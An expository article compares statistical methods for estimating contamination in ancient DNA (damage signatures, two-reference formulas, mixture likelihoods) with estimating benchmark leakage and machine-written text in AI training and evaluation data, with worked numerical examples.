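# Authenticating Uncontaminated Evaluation Data with Methods from Ancient DNA Research

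## What contamination means for ancient DNA and for evaluation data

Ancient DNA is DNA from old remains such as bones, teeth and hair, usually recovered in short, chemically altered pieces. Anyone who sequences it has to show that the result came from the specimen and not from the archaeologist who dug it up, so geneticists have built statistical methods to estimate how much of the DNA in a sample is modern. People who evaluate AI models have similar worries about their data. A model may have seen the test questions during training, which makes its score weaker evidence of its ability. A collection of text that should be entirely human-written, or entirely from before a certain date, may contain machine-written or later text. In each case, an auditor (anyone who checks such material) wants to know the contaminated share c, which is the fraction of DNA reads, documents or test items that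 are foreign or compromised.

### How foreign DNA gets into a specimen

A DNA molecule is a chain built from four chemical bases, A, C, G and T, and a DNA sequence is the order of those bases, written as letters. Sequencing machines work on fragments of the chain and return the sequence of each one, called a read. According to *On Contamination of Symbolic Datasets* (Pearson, 2020), a read is between a few dozen and a few hundred bases long. Because a read comes from a single molecule, it normally has a single origin. A read that comes from the specimen itself is called endogenous.

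Old bones hold little DNA of their own. Ibrahim, El-Shorbagy and colleagues (2026) explain in *Ancient mitochondrial DNA analysis of human remains* that a living cell keeps its DNA-cutting enzymes in separate compartments and repairs damage as it occurs. Both protections end at death, and enzymes, water and reactive oxygen then break the DNA into short pieces and change some of its bases. In time, many of the pieces become too short to recover. The pace depends heavily on temperature, moisture and soil chemistry, so age alone is a poor guide to how much DNA is left. Peyrégne and Prüfer (2020) write in *Present-Day DNA Contamination in Ancient DNA Datasets* that little remains even in favourable conditions.

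Meanwhile, microbes colonise the decaying tissue, DNA from the surroundings seeps into the bone, and the people who excavate and handle it leave their own DNA. Laboratory equipment and reagents add a little more. Most of the microbial material is easy to remove. Researchers align each read to a reference genome, which means finding where it fits in a known genome, and a bacterial read doesn't fit anywhere in a human one. But if the specimen is a human or a Neanderthal, alignment can't filter out a curator's DNA, because those reads also fit the reference genome.

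In 1994 a team reported DNA from bones more than 80 million years old, apparently a dinosaur's, but later analysis traced the DNA to a human source. Subtler errors from contamination are probably worse, because they look plausible. Peyrégne and Prüfer warn that modern human DNA can create false signs of interbreeding or make an ancient group look more closely related to living people than it was.

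Clean rooms, protective clothing and irradiated reagents help reduce contamination. Laboratories also run negative controls, which are blank samples that go through the same steps with no bone in them. A blank can reveal only DNA that got in at the laboratory, so it won't detect the contamination already on a skull that spent ninety years in a museum drawer. Geneticists therefore estimate c from the final reads, whatever precautions they took. They can use places in the genome where the specimen and the contaminant differ, the chemical damage that comes with age, or signs of a second person. For example, a male has one X chromosome, so two versions of the same stretch of it suggest that some of the DNA came from someone else.

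A contaminated sample can still be useful if there is a decent estimate of c. Peyrégne and Prüfer describe a study that used data with up to 65 per cent contamination to determine how late Neanderthals were related to early ones, which was possible because the analysis accounted for the contamination.

### How test items reach a language model

A language model is a program that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, a token being a word or a piece of a word. Developers train it on a corpus, a very large body of text that comes mostly from the web. Training adjusts the model to reduce a quantity called the loss, which Al-Lawati, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant*, write as

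L = −Σ log P(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁),

where xₜ is the token at position t, the vertical bar means "given", and the sum runs over all the tokens of the text. With natural logarithms, a token to which the model gave a probability of 0.9 adds about 0.1 to the loss, and one to which it gave 0.01 adds about 4.6. Training pushes this sum down on the texts in the corpus, so a model tends to give those texts higher probabilities than it otherwise would. That leaves a trace for an auditor to look for. A number computed from the model's behaviour on a text in order to pick up the trace is a membership score.

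A text can also have high probabilities simply because it is predictable. *DMAP* notes that what a probability means depends on how many continuations were reasonable at that point. A probability of 0.3 is strangely low for "Wednesday" after "Monday, Tuesday," but rather high for any particular word after "She opened the".

A benchmark is a fixed set of test items with known answers. MMLU, for example, consists of four-option questions on school and professional subjects, and GSM8K consists of grade-school arithmetic problems. Benchmark contamination is the presence of such items, or close versions of them, in a model's training data. An item that was in the training data is called an exposed item. Contamination can affect scores. Al-Lawati and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which accuracy fell by up to 13 per cent, in model families such as Mistral, when testers replaced GSM8K with a new,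 unpublished set of similar problems.

The simplest route to contamination is copying, in which a crawler collecting web pages for a corpus picks up a published benchmark. A developer can filter out the original page, but by then, as Al-Lawati and colleagues note, copies exist in code repositories, on discussion forums and in other datasets. *A Comprehensive Survey of Contamination Detection Methods in Large Language Models* (2024) estimates that most, if not all, public benchmarks with answers eventually reach the commonly used training collections.

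Benchmark items can also enter a model's training data during post-training, the stage after the main training run in which developers use smaller, curated sets of questions and answers. Language models often write these sets. *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples* (2023) reported benchmark items in CodeAlpaca, a set of programming exercises that one of OpenAI's GPT models had generated. Without anyone intending it, a model that has learned parts of a benchmark can reproduce them in the training data it writes for the next model. If it rewords them, a search for identical strings will miss them.

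Translation hides an item even better. In *Obscuring Data Contamination Through Translation*, Abbas, Shammaa and Awad (2026) trained four small open models on Arabic translations of benchmark items, then tested them on the English originals. English MMLU accuracy rose in all four as the amount of Arabic material grew. Mistral rose from 57.7 to 69.0 per cent, but Qwen only from 55.3 to 58.1. They also ran Min-K%++, a membership score built from token probabilities, on the English items. They measured its success by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen exposed item scores higher than a randomly chosen unexposed one. On MMLU it stayed between 0.33 and 0.44, below the 0.5 expected from guessing. The set-up is artificial because the models were deliberately trained on the translated test items shortly before the test, so the size of the gains does not indicate how much a few stray translations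 in a web crawl would raise scores. But the experiment shows that a model can benefit from exposure that a standard detection method misses.

### Foreign text in a corpus, and a test inside a model

People use "contamination" to mean two different things. *Model Collapse and the Right to Uncontaminated Human-Generated Data*, a legal essay, uses it for AI-written text in training data, and notes that AI developers usually use it for leaked test items.

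Machine-written text in a corpus closely resembles contamination in ancient DNA, because foreign material has entered a sample that the auditor has and can examine document by document. *SynthSentry* (2026) assumes that any large web crawl is contaminated to an unknown degree. A team at Imperial College London, the Internet Archive and Stanford tried to measure the degree by running a detector over archived English-language websites from August 2022 to May 2025. They estimated that as much as 35 per cent contained AI-generated or AI-assisted text by the first half of 2025. The Decoder's *Researchers find AI text is making the internet more uniform* reports that the share was essentially zero before ChatGPT. Any such estimate includes the detector's errors.

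Temporal leakage is the presence of later text or knowledge in a corpus or model that should stop at a given date. In a corpus, it resembles the contamination of an ancient DNA sample, because newer material is mixed in with the old. An editor's introduction from 1985 in a collection of nineteenth-century novels corresponds to a curator's DNA in the sample.

The analogy is weaker in one respect, because a document can have two origins, as when a person drafts it and a model polishes it, or the reverse. Analyzing sentences instead of documents helps somewhat, though a sentence can also have two origins.

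Benchmark contamination runs in the opposite direction, with test items entering the model's training data. Most auditors cannot search that data, but the developer can. For *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta searched its training data for runs of eight tokens that also occurred in test items, and counted an item as contaminated when enough of its tokens lay in such runs. The results were still open to dispute. On SQuAD and MATH, a low threshold flagged a large share of the items, although the model gained nothing from them. On MMLU-Pro, the method flagged so many items that Meta could not estimate the gain reliably.

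An outside auditor has less evidence. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) ties the claims an auditor can make to the auditor's level of access. Someone who can see token probabilities can compute membership scores, while someone who sees only answers has to separate the effects of exposure from ordinary differences in difficulty. In both cases the auditor gives the model benchmark items and observes its behavior, so the benchmark corresponds to the sample and its items to the DNA reads.

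The substitution is imperfect because a test item is exposed only relative to a particular model, whereas the curator's DNA is foreign to the bone whichever laboratory sequences it. The same benchmark might have a c of 0.4 for one model and 0 for another whose training ended before anyone wrote the questions. Exposure also comes in degrees. Ulurmak and Kurban distinguish an exact copy of an item from a paraphrase, a template of its solution, a description of the benchmark and repeated public discussion of it, and suspect that these affect performance differently. An auditor therefore has to decide what counts as exposure before estimating how much there is.

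| | Ancient DNA | Synthetic or later text in a corpus | Benchmark contamination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specimen or sample | Reads from one bone | The corpus | The benchmark, relative to one model |
| Unit (the "read") | A read | A document or sentence | A test item |
| Contaminant | Present-day human DNA | Machine-written or later text | Exposed items |
| Clean reference group | Reads from remains of undisputed age | Text of known human origin and date | Items written after training ended |
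| Contaminated reference group | DNA of living people | Output of known models, or text of known later date | Items known to be in the training data |
| What the auditor examines | The read itself | The text itself | The model's response to the item |

### Marks of authenticity and marks of contamination

The most serious difference is that authentic ancient DNA carries a mark of its age, while most signals in text mark the contaminated material. Age damages DNA, most usefully through deamination, the decay of the base C into a form that sequencing machines read as T. Modern DNA largely lacks this damage, so finding it is positive evidence that a read is old. In text, a watermark, meaning a statistical pattern that a developer builds into a model's word choices, marks machine-written text, and a high membership score indicates that an item was exposed. Authentic text has no mark of its own,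 so an auditor has to argue from the absence of these signals.

Suppose, for illustration, that 30 per cent of the reads in a sample are modern, that 30 per cent of the ancient reads show damage at an end, and that sequencing errors make 1 per cent of the modern reads look damaged. A geneticist who keeps only the reads that show damage discards almost four-fifths of the data, but only about 1.4 per cent of the remaining reads are modern. Now suppose that machines wrote 30 per cent of a corpus and that 40 per cent of this machine-written text carries a detectable watermark. If an auditor discards every document with a detectable watermark and has no false alarms, about 20 per cent of the remaining corpus is still machine-written, and the procedure provides no way to separate it from the rest.

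Peyrégne and Prüfer describe how researchers selected damaged reads from heavily contaminated data to reconstruct the mitochondrial genome (the small, separate genome in the cell's energy-producing parts) of a Neanderthal ancestor. The remains came from Sima de los Huesos in Spain and were over 400,000 years old. However, selecting damaged reads does not exclude contamination that is old enough to have decayed too.

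The same asymmetry appears in research on student writing. *Detecting AI-Generated Essays in Writing Assessment* (2026) accepts a watermark as evidence that a compliant model wrote a text, but does not accept its absence as proof of a human author. For benchmarks, Ulurmak and Kurban want auditors to report "no contamination detected" as a result that holds only for the method and level of access used, not as evidence of a clean corpus, and the Arabic experiment illustrates why.

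Human writing can also leave marks. Keystroke logs record pauses and backtracking, and *Who Wrote This?* (2026) recommends draft histories and signed records for cases where origin really matters. Ancient bones acquired their marks without anyone planning for it, but someone has to collect these records during the writing, and nobody did for most of the text in a web crawl.

The difference matters for DNA methods that rely on damage. Methods that rely on known differences between specimen and contaminant already use marks in both, so they should lose less when applied to text.

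### Earlier uses of the comparison

Searches of arXiv and the open web in late 2026 found two texts that compare ancient DNA with AI data, but neither applies a DNA estimator to a benchmark or a language model. There may be others in the biomedical literature and discussion forums.

*Damage Is the Authentication* (2026), a blog post by the vendor Vibe Agent Making, likens DNA damage to watermarks and signed records of origin. The comparison works for a reader who wants to confirm that a text came from a particular source. It is backwards for an auditor looking for human writing, because the watermark is then on the contaminant. The post concedes that watermarks, unlike decay, require the producer's cooperation, and it offers no way to estimate c.

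The other is a statistics paper, *Robust-by-Design Distributional Learning from Contaminated Samples* (Gligić and Farahi, 2026). Gligić and Farahi open with the history of ancient DNA and argue that datasets scraped from the web also mix a target population with an unknown contaminant. They propose their own method for learning from the clean part of the data. It takes a rough score for every case, such as a classifier's confidence, and exact labels for a small random subset. It then uses the scores' errors on that subset to correct the calculation for the whole pool. In a simulated regression the scores were poor, with an AUROC of 0.66, but the corrected method still had about 35 per cent less error than using the labelled subset alone. They also tested the method on data about the strength of concrete and on images of handwritten digits.

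An auditor could use this design for a corpus if somebody could establish the true origin of a few hundred randomly chosen documents, and those labels alone would give an estimate of c. With a closed model, outsiders can't get exact labels for even a handful of randomly chosen items. Geneticists also can't look up which reads came from the curator, so they compare the sample with material of known origin.

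## Calculating the contaminated share from two reference groups

Comparing a sample with material of known origin requires a number that tends to differ between clean and contaminated cases. It might be how often a read shows damage, how often a document contains a certain word, or how high a test item's membership score is. Suppose the number averages f₀ in a clean reference group and f₁ in a contaminated one. A sample in which a share c of the cases is contaminated should then average

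f = (1 − c)·f₀ + c·f₁,

and rearranging this gives

c = (f − f₀) / (f₁ − f₀).

c is how far the sample's value lies from the clean value towards the contaminated one. The simplest version uses diagnostic positions, where the specimen and contaminant are known to differ. If every contaminating read has one variant there and every endogenous read has the other, f₀ is 0, f₁ is 1, and c is the fraction of reads with the contaminant's variant. Peyrégne and Prüfer describe the general formula as extending this count to any statistic whose value geneticists can predict for both sources.

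### How a wrong reference value changes the answer

*AuthentiCT* (Peyrégne and Peter, 2020) applied the formula to Neanderthal remains. Its statistic measures how often a sample shares newer genetic variants with the genome of a present-day African. The value is 0.176 for Neanderthal DNA and 0.275 for the genome of a present-day European, which represented the contaminant. If the value for a bone is 0.196, then c = (0.196 − 0.176)/(0.275 − 0.176), or about 20 per cent.

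If this Neanderthal came from a population whose true clean value was 0.186, the same observation would give c = 0.010/0.089, or about 11 per cent. The error of 0.01 in the reference value would have almost doubled the estimate, and a clean bone from that population would have looked 10 per cent contaminated. Peyrégne and Peter chose a statistic that varies little between individuals of the same population, which reduces this risk but can't remove it for a population that nobody has sequenced.

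The contaminated value matters less in this example. Raising it by the same amount, from 0.275 to 0.285, lowers c only from 20 to 18 per cent. In general, a small error δ in f₀ shifts c by about (1 − c)·δ/(f₁ − f₀), and the same error in f₁ shifts it by about c·δ/(f₁ − f₀). An auditor who expects light contamination should therefore put most of the effort into the clean reference group. Both shifts grow as the gap between f₀ and f₁ shrinks.

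When contamination is heavy, by contrast, an error in the reference value for the contaminant affects the estimate more than an equal error in the value for clean material. Wall and Kim (2007), in *Inconsistencies in Neanderthal Genomic DNA Sequences*, reanalysed two datasets of nuclear DNA (DNA from the cell nucleus) that different teams had obtained from one Neanderthal fossil and that had led them to conflicting conclusions. They looked at places in the genome where living people vary and counted how often the Neanderthal sequence had the newer variant. In the larger dataset the figure was 32.9 per cent. They expected 37.0 per cent for modern human DNA. For real Neanderthal DNA they used 21.8 per cent, the figure for the shortest fragments in the same dataset, because old DNA tends to be in short pieces. This gives c = 11.1/15.2, or 73 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from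 51 to 97. Raising the modern value by two points would reduce the estimate to 65 per cent, while lowering the Neanderthal value by two points would raise it only to 76.

Epidemiologists call the formula the Rogan–Gladen correction, after a 1978 paper by Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen on using an imperfect screening test to estimate how common a disease is. In their setting, f is the share of people who test positive, f₀ is the false-positive rate, and f₁ is the sensitivity, meaning the share of real cases that the test detects. *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?* (Shihab, Akter and Sharma, 2026) relates its estimate of benchmark contamination to this correction.

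The correction works for any detector of machine-written text. Suppose a detector flags 12 per cent of 1,000 documents, and in tests it flagged 4 per cent of human documents and 60 per cent of machine-written ones. Then c = 0.08/0.56, or about 14 per cent, with a 95 per cent interval of roughly 11 to 18 per cent. That interval reflects only the size of the sample and doesn't account for an unrepresentative reference group. If the detector's false-positive rate on this kind of writing is really 10 per cent, c is 0.02/0.50, or 4 per cent, which is well outside the interval.

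False-positive rates can differ that much, or more. *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (Liang, 2026) tested seven detectors that were widely used in March 2023. They misclassified more than half of the essays that non-native speakers had written for an English test, but almost none of the essays by American eighth-graders. An auditor who used the eighth-graders as the clean reference group would take f₀ to be near 0, and could conclude that a wholly human collection of non-native writing was mostly machine-written. These detectors are old, but any detector needs a clean reference group that resembles the clean part of the sample.

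When f is lower than f₀, the formula gives a negative c. This can happen by chance when there is little or no contamination. A clearly negative c means something is wrong with the reference values, so it's better to report it than to round it up to zero.

### The likelihood form

An average uses only part of the information in a sample. Some cases are nearly conclusive and others are ambiguous, and a better estimate would weight them accordingly. Let P_clean(x) be the probability of observing case x if it is clean, and P_contaminated(x) the probability if it is contaminated. If the cases are independent, the probability of the whole sample is the product

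L(c) = ∏ᵢ [(1 − c)·P_clean(xᵢ) + c·P_contaminated(xᵢ)].

This is the likelihood of a mixture model, and the estimate is the value of c between 0 and 1 that makes it largest. Since a product of thousands of small probabilities is awkward to compute, programs maximise its logarithm. Leaving out a part that does not depend on c, that logarithm is

Σᵢ log(1 − c + c·rᵢ), where rᵢ = P_contaminated(xᵢ) / P_clean(xᵢ).

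A case with r = 1 is equally likely whether it is contaminated or clean, so it does not affect the estimate of c. In a comparison between c = 0 and c = 0.2, a case that is ten times more likely if contaminated adds log 2.8, or 1.03, in favour of 0.2. A case that is ten times more likely if clean subtracts only 0.20, because a sample with 20 per cent contamination should still contain many clean cases. It therefore takes about five cases of the second kind to cancel one of the first.

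When both sets of probabilities are fixed, the curve has a single peak (unless every r is 1, when it is flat). A computer can find the peak by trying 0, 0.01, 0.02 and so on. It can also start from a guess, use it to calculate each case's probability of being contaminated, take the average of those probabilities as the next guess, and repeat until the guess settles. If each case has only a yes-or-no result, such as whether a detector flagged it, the peak is exactly at (f − f₀)/(f₁ − f₀), or at 0 or 1 if the formula gives a value outside that range. The Rogan–Gladen correction is therefore a special case of the mixture likelihood.

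AuthentiCT, the program Peyrégne and Peter wrote, estimates more unknowns because it fits the pattern of damage in the ancient reads together with c. It uses a standard algorithm called L-BFGS-B, which uses the slope of the likelihood to search for its maximum while keeping each unknown within set limits. The curvature at the maximum then gives the standard error. If the peak is sharp, slightly different values of c fit much worse, so the standard error is small.

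Work on language models uses the same mixture. Liang uses it to estimate from adjective frequencies how much of a collection of peer reviews is machine-written. Shihab and colleagues use it to estimate the share of a benchmark that a model saw in training, although they work with average scores and don't maximise the likelihood.

| | Peyrégne and Peter | Liang | Shihab and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
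| One case | A read | A sentence | All of a model's output on one test item |
| Source of the clean probabilities | A model of DNA damage, fitted to the sample | Human reviews from before ChatGPT | Items known to be absent from the added training data |
| Source of the contaminated probabilities | A model of DNA without damage | Reviews that a language model wrote on request | Items known to be in the added training data |
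| Result | The most likely c | The most likely c | A lower limit on c, from the ratio of average differences |

### When many values of c fit equally well

A geneticist cannot calculate c, the contaminated share, from the sample alone. In the illustrative bone from earlier, 30 per cent of the reads are modern. Damage appears at an end in 30 per cent of the ancient reads and 1 per cent of the modern ones, so 21.3 per cent of all the reads show damage. A geneticist who knows the ancient and modern rates can recover c, since (0.213 − 0.30)/(0.01 − 0.30) = 0.30.

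A geneticist who knows only the modern rate can't calculate the contaminated share. The sample could be entirely ancient, with age damage in only 21.3 per cent of the reads, or it could be almost 80 per cent modern, with age damage in every ancient read. Every value in between fits just as well, and sequencing more of the bone won't help.

Knowing only the ancient rate is much more useful here. If 30 per cent of ancient reads show damage, at most 0.213/0.30, or 71 per cent, of the reads can be ancient, so c is at least 29 per cent. In general, a clean reference group on its own gives a lower limit on c, and a contaminated one gives an upper limit. How close the limit is to the truth depends on how much the missing group resembles the known one.

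Statisticians call this task mixture proportion estimation. A quantity is identifiable if the data could in principle determine it, and *Rethinking Class-Prior Estimation for Positive-Unlabeled Learning* (2020) gives a short proof that c isn't identifiable from one reference group alone. Suppose a corpus is 30 per cent machine-written, and an auditor has examples of machine-written text but none of human text. If two-thirds of the machine-written documents are relabelled as human, the corpus becomes 10 per cent "machine" and 90 per cent "human", and two in nine of the "human" documents read exactly like machine output. The documents themselves haven't changed, so both descriptions fit the corpus equally well.

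In 2010, Blanchard, Lee and Scott proposed an assumption called irreducibility to rule out such descriptions. It requires that the unknown group not be a mixture containing the known one. In the example, human writing must not include a portion that has the same distribution as machine output. The true c is then the largest value that fits. According to *Mixture Proportion Estimation Beyond Irreducibility* (2023), almost all later methods rely on this assumption or a stricter one.

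Whether the assumption is reasonable depends on what the auditor measures. It fails for the damaged bone if the geneticist looks at only one end of each read, because 70 per cent of the ancient reads are undamaged there, as are nearly all the modern ones. Geneticists avoid this problem by using more of each read. For instance, they can take the reads with damage at one end, which are almost certainly ancient, and use the other end to estimate how common damage is in ancient DNA. Similarly, human and machine writing could be easy to tell apart overall and still overlap badly on a single feature such as sentence length.

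Irreducibility also doesn't guarantee how much data is enough. *Mixture Proportion Estimation and PU Learning* (2021) notes that, in the worst case, estimates can approach the true value arbitrarily slowly. Later methods, including those of Scott (2015) and of Ramaswamy, Scott and Tewari (2016), get better guarantees from stronger assumptions. *A Variational Approach for Learning from Positive and Unlabeled Data* (2019) makes the strong assumption that some kinds of case occur only in the known group. If 2 per cent of machine-written documents contain a phrase that no human uses, and 0.6 per cent of the corpus contains it, then c is 0.6/2, or 30 per cent. This is the two-reference formula with f₀ equal to 0. *Mixture Proportion Estimation Beyond Irreducibility* instead assumes a weaker condition than irreducibility and gives a procedure that corrects existing methods when only the weaker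 condition holds.

The problem arose in practice when Wall and Kim used a likelihood instead of the simple formula. They estimated that 78 per cent of the larger Neanderthal dataset was modern, but a model with no contamination, in which 94 per cent of modern European ancestry came from Neanderthals, fitted almost as well. The log-likelihoods differed by 1.06, so the data were only about three times as probable under contamination. Wall and Kim preferred contamination mainly because fossils and earlier genetic work made such a large Neanderthal contribution very unlikely. That was sensible, but much of the evidence therefore came from outside the dataset.

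For a closed AI model, an outside auditor usually has neither reference group. Shihab and colleagues point out that c is then not identifiable without extra assumptions, because the auditor could treat any pattern of scores as the normal pattern for clean items. Even with both groups, c cannot be calculated if exposure does not affect the chosen score, because f₀ and f₁ are then equal and the formula divides zero by zero.

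### Choosing the unit

All of this assumes that the auditor has decided what c is a share of. The same bone can have several correct values of c, depending on which DNA is counted. A cell has one nucleus but many mitochondria, and the ratio of mitochondrial to nuclear DNA varies greatly between samples. Suppose that 20 per cent of a sample's nuclear DNA is modern, and that the ratio is 1,000 in the specimen's own DNA but 100 in the contaminant's. For every 100 units of nuclear DNA, the sample then contains 80,000 units of mitochondrial DNA from the specimen and 2,000 from the contaminant, so mitochondrial contamination is only 2.4 per cent.

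Furtwängler, Reiter and colleagues (2018), in *Ratio of mitochondrial to nuclear DNA affects contamination estimates*, found three bone samples much like this. Less than 3 per cent of their mitochondrial DNA was contamination, but estimates from the X chromosome, which is nuclear, were between 16 and 30 per cent. The exact nuclear figures are uncertain because the researchers could not determine the sex of the individuals. They advise particular caution about using mitochondrial estimates for nuclear DNA when the ratio of mitochondrial to nuclear DNA is above 200. *ContamLD*, which compared methods on 439 ancient males, reports disagreements in both directions. *Computational analysis of human skeletal remains in ancient DNA and forensic genetics* adds that the ratio can vary within a single bone. Wall and Kim weren't reassured that the team behind the larger Neanderthal dataset had found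 little mitochondrial contamination, because nuclear contamination could still have been high.

Even within nuclear DNA, the share of reads that are modern can differ from the share of bases, because modern fragments are often longer. If 20 per cent of the reads are modern and they are twice as long as the rest, a third of the bases are modern. Damage methods such as AuthentiCT estimate the share of reads. Methods that use known genetic differences estimate the share of bases, since a longer read is more likely to cover a position where the reference groups differ. Peyrégne and Peter therefore compared the two approaches only on reads that covered such positions, and the estimates agreed closely, with a correlation of 0.98.

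The arithmetic is the same for text. If 200 of 1,000 documents are machine-written and twice as long as the others, the share is 20 per cent of documents but a third of the words. The gap is wider when documents have mixed authorship. If one sentence in five is machine-written in every document, the share is 20 per cent of sentences, but 100 per cent of documents contain some machine-written text. Liang mainly uses sentences, reasoning that reviewers are more likely to generate parts of a review than all of it. A version that used whole documents tended to overestimate c slightly in tests.

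The natural unit in a benchmark is the test item, but an auditor can easily count the same item more than once. Asking a model each of 500 questions ten times produces 5,000 responses that are not all independent of one another. Shihab and colleagues treat all the responses to one item as a single outcome, and they group paraphrases and near-duplicates with the original item. They also distinguish the share of the benchmark that was used in training from the share of the audited items that was. If a developer trained on 100 of a benchmark's 1,000 items, and an auditor examines 200 items that include 40 of those 100, c is 10 per cent for the benchmark and 20 per cent for the audited set.

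## How DNA damage shows that a sequence is old

Chemical damage can distinguish old DNA from modern DNA even when the specimen and the contaminant are genetically almost identical, as an early European farmer and a European curator may be. Using damage also avoids the need for reference groups, because modern DNA has almost none and researchers can estimate the old DNA's damage level from the sample itself.

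### How the damage arises

DNA has two strands, and each base on one pairs with a base on the other, C with G and A with T. After death the strands break. Enzymes do much of the early cutting. Water then continues it more slowly, as a strand loses an A or G base and its backbone snaps at the weakened spot. *PyDamage* (Borry, Hübner and colleagues, 2021) reports that the fragments soon shrink to under 150 bases, with a median typically below 75.

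The two strands of DNA rarely break at exactly the same place, so at many fragment ends one strand extends past the other. The bases on this overhang have no partner. According to Peyrégne and Peter, cytosine (C) decays into uracil about a hundred times faster in single-stranded DNA than in double-stranded DNA. The sequencer reads uracil as T, so the read has a T where the reference genome has a C, which is called a C-to-T mismatch.

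Overhangs vary in length. The outermost base of a fragment is often in one, the tenth base seldom. If pᵢ is the probability that position i was single-stranded, the expected rate of C-to-T mismatches there is

pᵢ·r_ss + (1 − pᵢ)·r_ds,

where r_ss and r_ds are the fractions of cytosines that have decayed in single-stranded and double-stranded DNA. Suppose that half of all fragment ends have an overhang, that each overhang has a two-thirds chance of continuing for another base, and that r_ss is 50 per cent and r_ds 0.5 per cent. The mismatch rate is then about 25 per cent at the first base, 17 at the second and 1 at the tenth. This steep fall from the end towards the middle is the damage signature. Sequencing errors and ordinary genetic differences also produce C-to-T mismatches, but they don't concentrate at the ends of fragments in this way.

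Chemists call the two ends of a strand 5′ and 3′ ("five prime" and "three prime"). With some laboratory methods, C-to-T mismatches appear at both ends. With others, the 3′ end has G-to-A mismatches instead, because an enzyme fills in the gap opposite an overhang and pairs a decayed C with an A.

The signature separated DNA from different sources in a Neanderthal bone from Vindija Cave in Croatia. *No Ancient DNA Damage in Actinobacteria from the Neanderthal Bone* (Zaremba-Niedźwiedzka and Andersson, 2013) compared reads from the Neanderthal's own genes with reads from *Streptomyces*-like bacteria in the same sample. The Neanderthal reads had a large excess of C-to-T and G-to-A changes. The bacterial reads had no more changes than sequencing errors would produce, probably because the bacteria grew inside the bone long after the Neanderthal died. Both sets of reads went through the same laboratory,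 so the processing can't have caused the difference.

Fragment length is a much weaker sign that DNA is old, even though old DNA has had more time to break. Knapp, Lalueza-Fox and Hofreiter (2015) report in *Re-inventing ancient human DNA* that endogenous and contaminating fragments overlapped in length in every Neanderthal sample studied up to then. Wall and Kim used the shortest fragments in a dataset to represent real Neanderthal DNA, and if some of those were modern, their estimate of 73 per cent contamination was too low. In *A new model for ancient DNA decay based on paleogenomic meta-analysis*, Kistler, Ware and colleagues (2017) found no correlation between fragment length and age across 185 ancient datasets, even after allowing for climate. They suggest that DNA breaks up quickly at first and then much more slowly. Porrelli, Fornasiero and colleagues (2026), in *Patterns of aDNA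 damage through time and environments*, did find shorter fragments in older herbarium specimens, which are stored dry, but age explained only 17 per cent of the variation in length.

### Measuring the damage

Two widely used programs quantify the signature. The first, mapDamage, measures it across a whole sample. For each position near the ends of the reads, it counts how often a C in the reference genome appears as a T. It then estimates the overhang length and decay rates that best explain the counts. The decay rate within overhangs is higher than the mismatch rate at the first base (50 per cent against 25 per cent in the example) because many fragment ends have no overhang.

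PMDtools scores each read by dividing its probability if it is ancient by its probability if it is modern, then taking the natural logarithm. This ratio is the inverse of r in the mixture likelihood, so high scores point to old DNA. Suppose that a C at the first position has become a T in 25 per cent of ancient reads but only 0.1 per cent of modern ones. A T there is 250 times as probable if the read is ancient, so it adds 5.5 to the score. An intact C lowers the score by only 0.3, since most ancient reads also have one there. The recommended threshold for calling a read ancient is 3, which corresponds to a ratio of about 20 to 1. Researchers can keep only the reads above the threshold, but many ancient reads fall below it, so counting the rest as contamination would greatly overstate c.

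### Estimating c from the two ends of a read

Suppose that half the reads in a sample are modern and undamaged, and that 40 per cent of the ancient reads have damage at any given end. Over the whole sample, 20 per cent of reads then have damage at the 3′ end. Now take only the reads with damage at the 5′ end. All the modern reads drop out, so the rate of 3′ damage in this group is the ancient rate, 40 per cent. A geneticist can measure both percentages without knowing c or having any other sample for comparison, and

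c = 1 − (overall rate) / (rate among reads with damage at the other end) = 1 − 0.20/0.40 = 50 per cent.

This is the two-reference formula with f₁ equal to 0 and with f₀ taken from reads that are almost certainly clean.

The method needs a lot of data, because a read is informative only if the reference genome has a base that can show damage at both ends of the read. If a fifth of the bases are C, about one read in 25 is informative. A sample of 10,000 reads would contain about 400 informative reads, and in the example only 80 of those would have damage at the 5′ end. Peyrégne and Peter could not use the method on datasets of that size.

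Renaud, Slon and colleagues (2015) built the comparison into contDeam, a program in their *Schmutzi* package. It estimates the ancient damage rates at each end of a read from the reads with damage at the other end, calculates the probability of every read under an ancient and a modern model, and finds the value of c that makes the whole sample most probable. It also accounts for the sequencer's estimate of the chance that each base is wrong.

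Their published figures for a heavily contaminated Neanderthal sample from Mezmaiskaya in Russia are enough to do the simple calculation by hand. At the 5′ end, 8.8 per cent of all reads had damage, against 17.3 per cent of reads that also had damage at the 3′ end, so c is about 49 per cent. The corresponding rates at the 3′ end were 13.3 and 25.8 per cent, which gives 48 per cent. A count at 111 diagnostic positions put the contaminated share of bases at 45 per cent, which is fairly good agreement for methods that use different evidence.

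The methods also agreed at a much lower level of contamination. Posth, Wißing and colleagues (2017), in *Deeply divergent archaic mitochondrial genome provides lower time boundary*, estimated c for a Neanderthal thigh bone from Hohlenstein-Stadel in Germany. Damage at the two ends of the DNA fragments gave 9.5 to 11.5 per cent, and diagnostic positions gave 5.4 to 12.2 per cent. A comparison with 256 modern mitochondrial genomes gave 9 to 11 per cent, but it started from the damage estimate, so it is less independent than it appears.

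The results for both bones could still be misleading if the method's assumptions failed. The method assumes that the contaminant is undamaged. If 10 per cent of the modern reads in the original example had damage at each end, the overall rate would be 25 per cent. Some modern reads would also enter the selected group and lower its rate from 40 to 34 per cent. The estimated contamination would then be 1 − 0.25/0.34, or about 26 per cent, when the true share is 50 per cent.

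The method also assumes that damage at one end of an ancient read doesn't make damage at the other end more likely. Suppose a bone has no contamination, but half its DNA comes from a well-preserved part, with damage at 20 per cent of ends, and half from a badly preserved part, with damage at 60 per cent. The overall rate is 40 per cent. Reads with damage at one end come mostly from the badly preserved part, so 50 per cent of them have damage at the other end too. The formula then gives a contamination estimate of 20 per cent, even though the bone has none.

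### Damage that comes in clusters

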